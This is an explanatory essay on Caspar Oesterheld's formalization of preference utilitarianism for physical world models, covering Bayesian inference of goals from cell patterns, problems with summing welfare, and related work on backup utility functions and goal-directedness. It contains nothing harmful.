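# Caspar Oesterheld's early work on formal preference utilitarianism and backup utility functions

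## Who wrote these papers, and the questions they address

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act morally. Between 2014 and 2018, Caspar Oesterheld worked on two questions in this field: what exactly people should tell a machine to bring about, and what should happen if that instruction turns out to be wrong. He addressed the first question in a paper for the philosophy journal *Synthese*, where he turned preference utilitarianism, a moral theory, into a mathematical formula. He addressed the second in a 2016 report for the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a research group on future suffering now called the Center on Long-Term Risk. The report is about backup utility functions, which are second, simpler goals that an AI adopts if its main goal fails set safety criteria.

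Oesterheld later did a good deal of work on decision theory, the study of what it means to choose rationally. In 2021 Oesterheld posted *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, and in 2024 a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems, which are choices that someone else has tried to predict.

### Stating a goal for a machine

Suppose a family tells a household robot to keep crumbs off the kitchen floor. The robot could do this by locking the family out of the kitchen. The family also wanted to keep eating there, but they didn't say so. Goal specification means stating what an AI should pursue, precisely enough for it to act on, and this is hard even for a chore. It is much harder for a moral goal such as "make the world better", because people disagree about what counts as better and seldom spell out what they mean.

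Around 2015, machine ethics was a young academic field with a literature scattered across philosophy and computer science. A typical problem is how often a care robot should ask again when a patient refuses a pill, and when it should call a doctor against the patient's wishes. Somebody has to give the robot a rule that a computer can follow. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) starts by complaining that most writers on ethics do not state their principles exactly enough for a computer to follow. He treats machine ethics as the same field as Friendly AI, the name the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used in 2001 for the project of building a benevolent machine intelligence.

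Oesterheld also favors formality because a formula would give people something definite to work on. Those who debate an informal principle often read its words differently, so they can disagree without noticing that they are discussing different things. Scientists and engineers are good at well-specified tasks but can do little with a question as vague as how to improve the world.

A goal can be precise and still be wrong, as the crumb instruction was. So the question of a fallback stays open even after somebody has written the main goal in symbols.

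Economists already had formulas for utilitarianism, most notably John Harsanyi, whose 1982 essay Oesterheld cites as very useful. Oesterheld objects that these formulas take as given a list of people and what each of them wants. They treat people as separate from the world they care about, as chess players are separate from the board. No move on the board can alter a player's mind, and the rules fix in advance what counts as winning. Real people's brains run on the same physics as everything else, and their wants come from physical processes. A machine that had only a physical description of the world would have no list of people, so it would have to work out which objects matter morally and what each of them wants.

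AI researchers had begun to build systems that learn preferences, and Nick Bostrom had discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a way to make an AI do what its engineers value. Oesterheld commented that most of this work still treated the agent as separate from its environment. He therefore moved the problem into a cellular automaton, a model world of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. He then used Bayesian inference, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to infer the preferences of a given pattern of cells.

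### Utility and two kinds of utilitarianism

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. A commuter might give 9 to a walk in the sun, 6 to a dry seat on the bus and 1 to a walk in the rain. In Oesterheld's work, each outcome is everything that ever happens in a world.

Numbers are needed because rankings cannot be added up across people, though a ranking would describe the commuter well enough. Suppose two flatmates are choosing dinner, and Anna prefers pizza to curry while Ben prefers curry to pizza. On rankings alone, they are tied. But if Anna gives pizza 8 and curry 5, and Ben gives pizza 2 and curry 9, curry wins by 14 points to 10. The sum means something only if a point of Anna's is worth as much as a point of Ben's, which is a large assumption that has long caused trouble in economics.

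Utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Its versions differ over what well-being is. Preference utilitarians measure it by how well everyone's preferences are satisfied, and hedonistic utilitarians by pleasure and suffering.

Hedonistic and preference utilitarianism usually agree, since people mostly want what makes them feel good, but not always. For example, a man who has written a poor novel asks his friends for their honest opinion. A kind lie would leave him happier, and he would never find out. A hedonistic utilitarian would judge the lie to be better, at least if it has no further effects. A preference utilitarian would count the man's unmet wish for the truth against the lie, even though he never feels worse for it.

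To write hedonistic utilitarianism in the language of physics, one has to specify which physical processes are pleasure and which are pain. Preference utilitarianism instead requires specifying what an object is trying to achieve, and this shows in the object's behaviour. Oesterheld notes that the usual tests for moral standing, such as sentience, personhood or the ability to suffer, are very hard to define as yes-or-no properties of an arbitrary physical system, and he connects moral standing with goal-directed behaviour instead. He does not offer this as a proof that preference utilitarianism is true, and a hedonistic utilitarian can fairly answer that ease of definition is a poor guide to what matters. Oesterheld returned to the hedonistic side of the question in 2018, with a follow-up on hedonic well-being.

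Oesterheld's version of preference utilitarianism also differs from those of its best-known proponents, R. M. Hare and Peter Singer. Most preference utilitarians ascribe preferences to humans or abstract agents and count them all equally, though Singer distinguishes a few classes of moral standing. Oesterheld, who works with cells in a grid, considers any physical object a candidate and uses mathematics to determine the degree to which it has a goal. Hare was writing for people who have to make decisions with limited time and knowledge, so he added a second level of everyday rules for them to live by. Oesterheld leaves that level out. He means his formula to state what would be best, not to be a procedure that a person could follow.

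### From a forum post to *Synthese*

About a year before the paper was published online, Oesterheld posted a *Request for feedback on a paper about (machine) ethics* on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. He was a student at the time and had never tried to publish anything. He had shown the draft to fellow students, a computer science professor and Brian Tomasik, who writes essays about reducing suffering. Tomasik and the professor both advised him to publish, and Tomasik suggested asking for feedback on LessWrong. The post drew few public replies, but several volunteers wrote to Oesterheld privately.

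The abstract in that post makes a stronger claim than the one in the journal. In the draft, Oesterheld aimed to use the perspective of machine ethics to identify preference utilitarianism as "the most promising approach to ...". The published abstract omits that claim but still offers a formalization as a first step. Oesterheld also wrote in the post that he was not a moral realist, meaning that he did not believe in moral facts that hold independently of what anyone thinks or wants. His formula is therefore best read as an attempt to make one moral outlook exact, not as a claim to have discovered the right one.

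Many LessWrong readers held that human values are too complex to fit into a short formula, and Oesterheld tried to answer this objection in advance. He replied that no computer could calculate the value of his formula, so one could argue that its complexity, in the technical sense of the length of the shortest program that produces it, was infinite. This answer is rather quick, because the formula still fits on one line, and the worry was that any such line would leave out something people care about. A stronger reply for a preference utilitarian would be that the complexity is in the preferences themselves and the formula only adds them up.

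In April 2015 Oesterheld posted a preprint on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before publication. He also submitted the paper to *Synthese*, which received it on 23 April, accepted it on 27 August and published it online on 16 September 2015. The print version followed in 2016, so some people cite it under that year. The copy now on arXiv is dated August 2018 on its first page, but Oesterheld notes that it differs from the journal text only in insignificant ways.

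Oesterheld gives the University of Bremen as his only affiliation in the typeset article, though the paper is easily grouped with the FRI report as part of one research programme. FRI's successor lists the paper on its website as one of its own publications, dated August 2016, almost a year after the journal put it online. The listing shows that the institute regarded the work as part of its output, but it does not show that Oesterheld was on the staff when he wrote it.

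Oesterheld's link with FRI's circle is older than the listing, though, and runs through Tomasik. Oesterheld thanks him in the acknowledgements for comments that led him to systematize the formalization. The paper's opening footnote on preference utilitarianism cites two of Tomasik's essays, and the references list a third, *Is there suffering in fundamental physics?* Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett had long observed that even very simple systems can be described as if they had goals. Oesterheld credits Tomasik's essays with the further idea that if goal-directed behaviour is everywhere, morally relevant preferences may be too. Without that idea, there would be little reason to look for preferences in a pattern of cells.

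The second main text, *Backup Utility Functions: A Fail-Safe AI Technique*, came a year after the first. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists it under October 2016, with Oesterheld as its author. People at the institute were already discussing the idea by then. Lukas Gloor and David Althaus had given a talk in San Francisco that August on worst-case AI safety and backup goals. The last paper in the series, a follow-up on hedonic well-being, came out in 2018.

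### The Foundational Research Institute and its focus on suffering

FRI came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Tomasik opened a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to find a name for a new organisation that would research future suffering. The institute dates from the same month. It was part of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss and German group, and its researchers looked for cooperative ways to reduce suffering on a very large scale, including the suffering of animals and of any digital minds that might one day exist. On 6 March 2020 the institute, which had by then moved to London, became the Center on Long-Term Risk. It said the new name reflected a new strategy of building a research community around the risk of such suffering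 (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of events that would bring about suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives factory farming as a historical catastrophe of the same general type. Meat producers killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020. The suffering in an s-risk would be far greater, because a civilisation that spread through space could contain vastly more beings than live on Earth. Somebody might cause the suffering deliberately, out of malice or revenge. It might also be a by-product of some other goal, as it is in farming, or occur without any agent causing it, like the suffering of wild animals today.

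Concern about s-risks does not require an unusual moral theory, since nearly everyone thinks enormous suffering is bad. FRI stood out for how much weight it gave to such suffering. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. Suppose a nurse has one free hour and can either relieve a patient's severe migraine or give ten comfortable patients a pleasant afternoon. On a moderate suffering-focused view, the nurse should relieve the migraine unless the pleasure would be very much greater. On the strictest views, no amount of pleasure could outweigh the pain, at least if the pain is bad enough.

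Classical utilitarians and many pluralists (who recognise several kinds of value) reject this special priority because they think great happiness and worthwhile lives can outweigh suffering. For them, securing a good future for very many people can matter more than removing a small risk of a terrible one.

The disagreement is partly about probabilities. The Center on Long-Term Risk concedes to its critics that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, so someone who expects the future to be very good on the whole has reason to put survival first. But it argues that very few people work on s-risks, so an extra researcher may achieve more there, and that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than bringing about an excellent one.

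The same thought motivated the 2016 report. A few months earlier, Gloor (2016) had argued in *Suffering-focused AI safety* that the futures in which an uncontrolled AI destroys humanity could still differ enormously in how much suffering they contain, and that researchers should look for "fail-safe" measures, which would reduce the suffering an AI causes if control over it fails. A backup utility function is one such measure. The formula in Oesterheld's *Synthese* paper, by contrast, adds up satisfied and frustrated preferences alike and gives suffering no extra weight, so a reader can accept or reject it without taking a view on FRI's priorities.

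## How the paper infers what a physical object wants

Harsanyi's formula takes the people and their utilities as given, so Oesterheld must determine which objects count as agents and what utility function each one has.

### A world made only of cells

Oesterheld chose cellular automata because they are much easier to handle than real physics. A few researchers, including Konrad Zuse and Stephen Wolfram, have suggested that our universe might be a cellular automaton, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The paper includes a picture of one state of a cellular automaton, showing cells on a square grid, and Oesterheld remarks that it is very unclear what the agents in it are and which preferences they have. A utilitarian has to identify both before adding up how well the preferences are satisfied.

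A world in the paper consists of a set of cells, a finite set of states that a cell can be in, and a transition rule that determines the next state of the whole world from its current one. The cells do not have to lie on a grid, and a cell's next state does not have to depend only on its neighbours.

For example, a system could consist of four cells in a ring, each on or off, where every cell copies the cell to its left at each step. If only cell 1 is on at step 0, then only cell 2 is on at step 1, and the "on" state keeps moving one cell per step, returning to cell 1 at step 4. The history is the endless sequence of the ring's states. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their states. Cells 1 and 2 form the structure "on, off" at step 0 and "off, on" at step 1.

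A structure is a snapshot of a single moment, so a woman who lives to eighty would be a very long series of structures. Any finite set of cells counts, which means that half a dog and a sofa cushion would together be a structure. Oesterheld accepts this and relies on the calculation that finds an object's goals to show that most objects have no significant ones.

### Dennett's idea in reverse

To tell what a pattern of cells wants, Oesterheld suggests thinking about how we would study a very odd organism. We could put it in different surroundings and see what it does to them. If the same quantity goes up wherever we put the organism, it may well want more of that quantity. We could also ask it, or look inside it and work out what it would do.

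This test needs two corrections. First, entropy (roughly, disorder) rises almost everywhere, including around the organism, but we wouldn't conclude that the organism wants disorder. Second, some goals are implausible from the start because they are so complicated or specific, such as wanting exactly 4,317 pebbles on the north side of a pond.

Oesterheld's method comes from Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The strategy works better for some things than for others, as examples in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) show. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe as an agent or as a mechanism. For a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants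 to win" is a far shorter description than a list of all the program's internal numbers.

Oesterheld infers a goal from an object, whereas Dennett predicts behaviour from a goal. But a purely physical world contains only the object's structure, with no "true intention" hidden behind it, so a probability that the structure has a certain goal would seem to have nothing to refer to. To address this, Oesterheld equates intention with purpose. He reads "u is the goal of this structure" as "something that wanted to maximise u chose this structure".

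Suppose a walker finds a corkscrew in a field. Someone who wanted to open wine would be far more likely to choose that shape than someone who wanted to dig, so the walker can infer what the object is for. The walker need not believe that anyone really chose the shape. Imagining the choice provides a model of how the data came about, which a statistician needs to draw an inference.

However, what a thing is for can differ from what it wants. A farmer who wanted cheap meat would choose the body of a modern broiler chicken, but it does not follow that the chicken wants to be cheap meat. A drawback of equating the two is that the formula would have to give the farmer's goal some weight when inferring what the chicken wants.

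### The formula and its parts

Write u for a utility function, str for a structure, and str@i for the fact that the structure exists at time step i. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(u | str@i) = P(str@i | u) × P(u) / P(str@i)

The left-hand side is the posterior probability of the goal u, given the structure. Oesterheld interprets it as the degree to which u matters to the structure.

P(u) is the prior, or how plausible the goal is before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests a prior from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which gives less weight to hypotheses that take longer to write down in some programming language. In the usual version, each extra bit halves the weight, so a goal that takes ten more bits to write down gets about a thousandth of the weight. The prior doesn't depend on whether a goal is moral, so a cruel goal can have a high prior if it is short.

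The likelihood P(str@i | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would choose this structure at step i. For any one goal, the likelihoods of all the structures that could fill the same cells add up to 1. Almost any structure would suit an agent who wanted to increase entropy, so each structure gets only a tiny share of the probability, and that goal is a poor explanation of any particular structure.

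The denominator, P(str@i), is the sum of prior times likelihood over all goals, and it makes the posteriors add up to 1. This treats the goals as mutually exclusive. Oesterheld also considers an alternative modelled on medical diagnosis, where a patient can have several diseases or none, but he keeps the simpler assumption. Every structure must therefore have a utility function. A meaningless structure should get a constant one, which gives every history the same number and so has no influence on what would be best.

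The time step i is there because the same pattern can appear twice on the same cells, say at steps 10 and 500. Without it, both structures would have the same utility function over the whole history, so the one at step 10 could not care about its own fate without caring equally about the other's. Oesterheld could have avoided this by applying each utility function only to the history from that structure's time onwards. He decided against it because of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to take just that box and leave a second one containing a thousand dollars. Some philosophers think the player's choice matters to what is already in the closed box, so a utility function that ignored the past could leave out something relevant.

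### An example with eight cells

The numbers in this example do not come from the paper. Eight cells can each be on or off, which allows 2⁸ = 256 structures. Suppose there are only three possible goals. The constant goal is to care about nothing, the simple goal is to have as many cells on as possible in the long run, and the complex goal is a long list of which cells should be on at which steps.

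Suppose we find one particular structure. Someone with the constant goal would pick at random, so they would choose it one time in 256. Someone with the simple goal would choose it one time in four, and someone with the complex goal one time in two.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 | 1/256 | 0.0023 | 0.02 |
| Simple | 0.3 | 1/4 | 0.0750 | 0.59 |
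| Complex | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.0500 | 0.39 |

The products add up to 0.1273, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The constant goal started with the most weight but drops to 2%, because it gives no reason to expect this structure over any other. The complex goal explains the structure twice as well as the simple one but started with a third of its weight, so it comes second. The formula then treats the structure as having both the simple and complex goals, in proportions of 59 to 39, rather than choosing one.

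Suppose instead that 200 of the 256 structures served the simple goal equally well, just as almost anything serves the goal of increasing entropy. The likelihood could then be at most 1/200, and the simple goal's posterior probability would fall from 0.59 to about 0.03.

The result also depends on the priors. If the simple and complex goals had each had a prior of 0.2, the complex goal would have scored higher, 0.66 to 0.33. Oesterheld says that the priors are ultimately subjective, so two people could agree about every cell in the world and still disagree about what a structure wants.

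A less obvious problem is that the method can give a structure a modest preference about something it cannot affect. If the simple goal were about cells too far away for these eight to influence, someone with that goal would have no reason to prefer one structure over another. The likelihood would then be 1/256, the same as for the constant goal, and the odds between the two goals would stay at the two to one set by the priors. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a similar case, a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way of looking for cheese as any other, so the mouse's behaviour cannot show whether it wants cheese.

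### What would a rational agent choose?

The likelihood requires a theory of rational choice, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Causal decision theorists favor the act with the best effects, while evidential decision theorists favor the act that would be the best news. In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist takes both boxes because the choice can't change whether the money is in the closed box. An evidential theorist takes only the closed box because people who do that usually find the money in it.

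Suppose the structure is a brain that is about to take only the closed box, and the predictor has already filled the boxes. An evidential theorist who wanted money would be happy to choose such a brain, so the likelihood of this brain given a desire for money is high. That likelihood is low for a causal theorist, who would choose a brain that takes both boxes. The preferences inferred from the brain therefore depend on which theorist is right about rationality.

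This is awkward in a deterministic world, where each state fixes the next. To compare a structure with its alternatives, we have to imagine a different pattern in its place. Roughly, a causal theorist would keep the past fixed, put in the new pattern and run the rule forward, even though the rule would never have produced that pattern from that past. An evidential theorist would keep the rule intact and ask what past could have led to the new pattern.

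Oesterheld concedes that a full definition of the likelihood seems to require resolving this dispute. The two decision theories agree about most everyday choices, so the dispute may make little difference for most structures, but a paper that aims to be exact still has to address it. Oesterheld also does not specify how much the imaginary chooser knows. A chooser who knew the whole world could pick a pattern that works in it only by luck, while one who knew less would want a pattern that works in many environments, which is closer to the test with the odd organism.

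### Telling preferences from mistakes

A more serious objection concerns people who are bad at getting what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function from behaviour. They assume that the program already has a complete and accurate description of what a person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. The program then has to split this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes.

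Without further assumptions, every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the natural remedy, preferring the simplest pair, does not work.

Suppose Maria plays decent chess but often loses. The sensible explanation is that she wants to win and makes certain kinds of mistakes. But her moves also fit three bad explanations: she wants nothing and just moves as she does, she wants to make exactly those moves and is perfectly rational, or she wants to avoid exactly those moves and always does what she wants least. A programmer with a record of her behaviour could write down any of these three with very little extra code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

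We can also reverse both halves of the sensible explanation, so that Maria wants to lose but chooses the moves least likely to make her lose. This version predicts the same moves and is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a wish from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the bad ones, because it has to include the strength of each bias in each situation. For instance, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They offer this as a conjecture, and their formal results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages. The minus-sign argument is more troubling because it does not need the conjecture. They conclude that the program needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that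 it cannot get these from observation alone.

Oesterheld's formula already contains such an assumption, since the prior covers only goals and the chooser is always approximately rational. This rules out the minus-sign explanation, because a rational agent who wanted games of chess lost would be unlikely to choose a brain that plays to win. Wanting nothing is still possible, but that is the constant goal, which did badly in the example. The goal of being exactly this structure is also still possible and fits perfectly, so Oesterheld relies on the prior to keep its probability low. With eight cells, specifying the exact pattern takes about eight bits, which divides the prior by 256 and cancels the advantage of the perfect fit over the constant goal.

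The reply works less well for real people. A rational agent who wanted to quit smoking would not choose the brain of a man who has repeatedly tried and failed to quit, so the formula would tend to assign him a preference for smoking. Allowing for random errors is not enough because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's errors are systematic, and repeated errors of one kind distort the inference. One could give the agent the man's biases, but someone would then have to decide which of his habits are biases.

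Oesterheld could answer that there are no true intentions, so the formula's output cannot be wrong about them. That answer is consistent, but it makes the definition of "approximately rational" a moral question, because the definition determines whether the man's next cigarette counts as satisfying a preference.

More recently, *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) similarly proves that, when someone chooses between pairs of options, any set of rewards and any pattern of attention can be combined with default habits that would produce exactly the observed choices. Neither more data of this kind nor a Bayesian prior can therefore by itself recover what the chooser would want on reflection. Researchers can make progress by restricting the kinds of mistake they consider. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and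 Lenaerts (2026) watched language models play three games about shared resources, and allowed for errors such as planning only one step ahead or repeating the last move. A small contribution could then mean either little concern for the other player or poor planning, and the method considers both explanations. Models of behaviour fitted to one game helped to predict choices in the others, which suggests that the estimates reflect something real, given the researchers' list of possible errors.

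### Versions that a computer can run

Nobody can compute Oesterheld's formula as it stands, but later researchers have developed related methods that can be computed, mostly for systems whose boundaries are already known. Orseau and colleagues used Bayes' theorem to estimate the probability that a triangle moving around a small grid was an agent with one of four goals rather than a device that only reacts to what is in front of it. The probability was close to 1 when the triangle went straight to a balloon and close to 0 when it ran in circles. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, cite Oesterheld's paper but note that it has no specific model of behaviour. They measure how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores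 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0. This measure doesn't separate wanting something from being able to get it, so Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what models achieved with what their measured abilities would have allowed, and found that most models of that time fell short. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also examined a language model's internal representations as it navigated a grid, and could partly read off its position, the location of the goal and its planned moves. Even in this simple setting, the model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs, and the researchers say that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

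## Adding up welfare across a whole world, and where the sum runs into trouble

Once every possible goal has a posterior probability, Oesterheld can define how well a history turns out for a structure. He multiplies the score that each goal gives the history by the probability of that goal, then adds up the results:

U(str@i) = Σᵤ P(u | str@i) × u(h)

Here h is the whole history, U(str@i) is the structure's welfare, and Σᵤ sums over all utility functions. The eight-cell structure in the earlier example had posteriors of 0.02 for the constant goal, 0.59 for the simple one and 0.39 for the complex one. Suppose a history scores 0, 0.8 and 0.2 on these goals, in that order. The structure's welfare is then 0.59 × 0.8 + 0.39 × 0.2, or about 0.55. Swapping the last two scores lowers its welfare to about 0.43.

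Statisticians call this kind of sum an expected utility, which usually suggests that there is also an actual utility to find out later. Since a structure has no true intentions to discover, Oesterheld considers its expected utility to be as actual as its utility can be.

The score u(h) covers all of history, including what happens after the structure no longer exists, so a dying man's last wish still counts after his death. Tomasik (2006) leans toward the same view in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* but isn't sure.

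### The global sum

To judge a whole world, Oesterheld adds up the welfare of every structure that ever exists in it:

W(h) = Σᵢ Σ_str Σᵤ P(u | str@i) × u(h)

The innermost sum is the welfare of one structure. The middle sum runs over all finite sets of cells at one time step, and the outer sum runs over all time steps from 0 onwards. The best history is the one with the largest W.

A long life consists of many structures, one or more for each moment, and the formula counts them all. A preference therefore weighs more the longer someone holds it. Tomasik reaches the same view differently, arguing that a being that wants something for a billion years should count for far more than one that wants it for a millisecond and then vanishes. He admits that this could make it more important to help old people than young ones, if the old have held their preferences for longer.

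Oesterheld compares his formula with Harsanyi's and with one from J. Gips's essay *Towards the Ethical Robot* in the 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*.

| Formula | Sum over all agents | Utility of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | Σᵢ Σ_str | Σᵤ P(u ∣ str@i) × u(h) |
| Harsanyi | Σₙ | Uₙ |
| Gips | Σₙ | wₙ × Uₙ |

Harsanyi adds up the utilities Uₙ of a given list of agents, numbered n. Gips also gives each agent a weight wₙ, which somebody has to supply. Oesterheld needs neither a list nor separate weights, because he relies on the posteriors to make most structures irrelevant. His formula still implies a weight for each structure, which is the probability that it has some goal other than the constant one. This was 0.98 for the eight-cell structure.

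### Moral standing by degree

Anyone using Harsanyi's formula has to decide whether to include a fish or an embryo in the sum. Oesterheld's formula doesn't require that decision, because a structure doesn't have to be alive, conscious or a person to count, and its moral standing is a matter of degree.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3*, philosophers including Neil Levy, Peter Carruthers and Shelly Kagan have also based moral standing on things like desires or agency, which need not involve consciousness. Few people would extend moral standing to a thermostat, though. Tomasik would give a thermostat's "preference" for 22.5 degrees an extremely small weight, and would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. He thinks complexity adds moral weight, so a mouse counts for more than a thermostat and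 a digital thermostat for more than a chemical bond.

Oesterheld's formula has no term for complexity of this kind. A thermostat suits a short, simple goal very well, so it could get a weight close to 1. The weights are probabilities, so the mouse's can't exceed 1. The formula might still favour the mouse because of the number of structures that make it up, but it doesn't guarantee Tomasik's ranking.

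### Comparing one individual's utility with another's

If u describes what someone wants, then so does 2u, since doubling every number leaves the order of the outcomes the same. But doubling changes the sum. In the example, doubling the scores for the simple goal would raise the structure's welfare from 0.55 to 1.02. Oesterheld says his approach makes this problem more explicit but does not solve it. He sets it aside, hoping that treating all individuals alike when working out their utility functions will be fair enough.

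In a footnote, Oesterheld mentions that one could restrict utilities to a range such as 0 to 1. With a prior like Solomonoff's, some restriction looks necessary. The formula sums over all utility functions, so it includes "u times a trillion" as well as u, and both explain a structure equally well. If "times a trillion" takes 20 extra bits to encode, the prior falls by a factor of about a million, but the utility rises by a factor of a trillion. Utility functions with extremely large values would then dominate the sum.

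Scaling every agent's utility to the same fixed range can also give trivial preferences too much weight. Tomasik describes an agent whose life has only two possible outcomes, eating 62 cookies or eating 63. On a common scale from 0 to 100, the last cookie counts as much for that agent as the difference between a fulfilling life and days of fatal torture does for someone else. Tomasik would weigh preferences by intensity instead, though that requires a way to measure it.

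The position of zero also matters, though Oesterheld does not discuss it. Suppose indifference scores 0 and all other goals score between 0 and 1. Giving preferences to an indifferent structure can then never lower its welfare. If the other goals instead score between −1 and 0, doing so can never raise it. This second scale is close to the philosopher Christoph Fehige's view, as Tomasik describes it, that we should satisfy those who have preferences but have no duty to create satisfied beings. The formula gives suffering no special priority, but a suffering-focused reader could largely introduce that priority by choosing where zero lies.

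### Sums that never settle

The sum over utility functions is the easier one to control. There are uncountably many utility functions, too many to put in a numbered list, so the sum can only be finite if almost all of its terms are zero. Oesterheld points out that Solomonoff's prior gives zero probability to every utility function that no program can compute, and the rest can be listed.

Adding up welfare over time is harder, because histories in his model never end. The ring of four cells described earlier, for example, repeats the same four states forever. If the structures have much the same posteriors in each cycle, the total grows without limit unless the welfare in one cycle is exactly zero. Two such worlds could both have infinite totals even if everyone in one was far better off. Nick Bostrom had described this as a general problem for ethics in his essay *Infinite Ethics* (2011).

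Oesterheld proposes comparing the two series term by term before summing. Suppose one history has a welfare of 2 at every step and another has 1. Both totals are infinite, but the differences are 1, 1, 1 and so on, which have a positive sum, so the first history is better. This fits common sense and handles many cases.

Adding up the differences in welfare between two histories doesn't always settle which is better. If one history has a welfare of 1, 0, 1, 0 and the other has 0, 1, 0, 1, with both patterns repeating forever, the running total of the differences keeps switching between 1 and 0. Oesterheld says that such histories are arguably incomparable, or that one may call them about equally good. The distinction matters for a machine that has to choose, because it could treat equally good options as interchangeable but would have no instruction for incomparable ones.

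The order of the terms can also change the answer. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on adds up to about 0.69. If we reorder the same terms so that two negative ones follow each positive one, the total is about 0.35. Bernhard Riemann proved that one can rearrange any series of this type to give any total. Sets of cells, unlike time steps, have no natural order, so somebody would have to choose one. Oesterheld acknowledges the problem for both the original sum and the comparison of differences, and leaves it open.

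### What nobody can calculate

No computer can evaluate the formula, even for a small simulated world, because Solomonoff's prior is incomputable and the sums cover all structures, all steps and all utility functions. To apply it to the real world, one would also have to translate it from cells into the actual laws of physics and have complete information down to the level of particles. Oesterheld lists these among the problems to solve before anyone could use the formula or an improved version of it.

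Oesterheld also sees that incomputability makes the formula hard to judge as a moral theory. Philosophers usually test a principle on cases and reject it if the verdicts are terrible, but nobody can work out this formula's verdicts. He worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories. He says that people may have to revise or even discard the formula, and that they could learn from its failure because it is so simple.

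### Trivial agents and overlapping ones

An invented example, not taken from Oesterheld, shows how trivial agents could dominate the sum. It uses the same three goals, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a structure that looks like noise. An agent with the constant goal would choose this structure one time in 256, and an agent with either of the other goals would choose it one time in 1,024. Bayes' theorem then gives about 86% of the weight to the constant goal, 11% to the simple goal and 4% to the complex one. The two real goals together still get about 14%, even though the structure fits both poorly.

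Such structures matter because there are so many of them. A world of just 20 cells contains 1,048,575 non-empty sets of cells at every step. If one of them is the eight-cell agent, with a weight of 0.98, and the rest are like the noise, the noise has a total weight of about 150,000. Its preferences don't cancel out, because the simple goal always outweighs the complex one by three to one, as it does in the priors. The sum would then mostly measure how well a history serves goals with short descriptions, whether or not anything in the world is pursuing them.

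This count leaves out the larger sets that contain the agent, which Oesterheld does not discuss. There are 4,096 sets that contain all eight of its cells plus some selection of the other twelve. If the extra cells make no difference to any of the goals, they lower the likelihood by the same factor for each goal, and that factor cancels out in Bayes' theorem. Each of these sets then has the same posteriors as the agent and the same welfare of 0.55, so together they add about 2,250 to the sum at each step. Counting them reduces the ratio of noise to agent in the sum to about 37 to one. A bigger world wouldn't reduce this ratio further, since each new cell doubles the number of sets on both sides.

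The sum counts an agent once for every set of cells that contains it. In a world of twenty cells, 4,096 sets contain a given agent of eight cells, but only 256 contain a given agent of twelve. If each agent needs all its cells, the smaller one counts sixteen times as much for no moral reason. In a world with infinitely many cells, every agent is part of infinitely many sets, so the sum can diverge even at a single time step.

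Tomasik (2015) raised the problem of overlap in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, three months before Oesterheld submitted his paper. Tomasik said that early drafts of Oesterheld's paper may have influenced him. He wrote that if we count all physical systems, we have to count his body, and also his body plus a cubic centimetre of air in front of his forehead. We would even have to count half of his brain together with half the brain of someone on the other side of the planet.

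As one remedy, Tomasik considers describing each kind of experience as a pattern of processing and counting only the smallest systems that fit it. This would exclude the air in front of his forehead. A similar rule for Oesterheld's formula might count a set only if removing any cell would change its posteriors. That would eliminate the 4,096 copies, but not minds inside other minds. Tomasik illustrates these with a thought experiment in which the people of China telephone one another to imitate a brain. If the whole country then has a mind, does the country minus one unimportant citizen have another? Tomasik found none of his remedies convincing and continued to identify individuals by rough judgement.

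### Happiness as believing that things are going well

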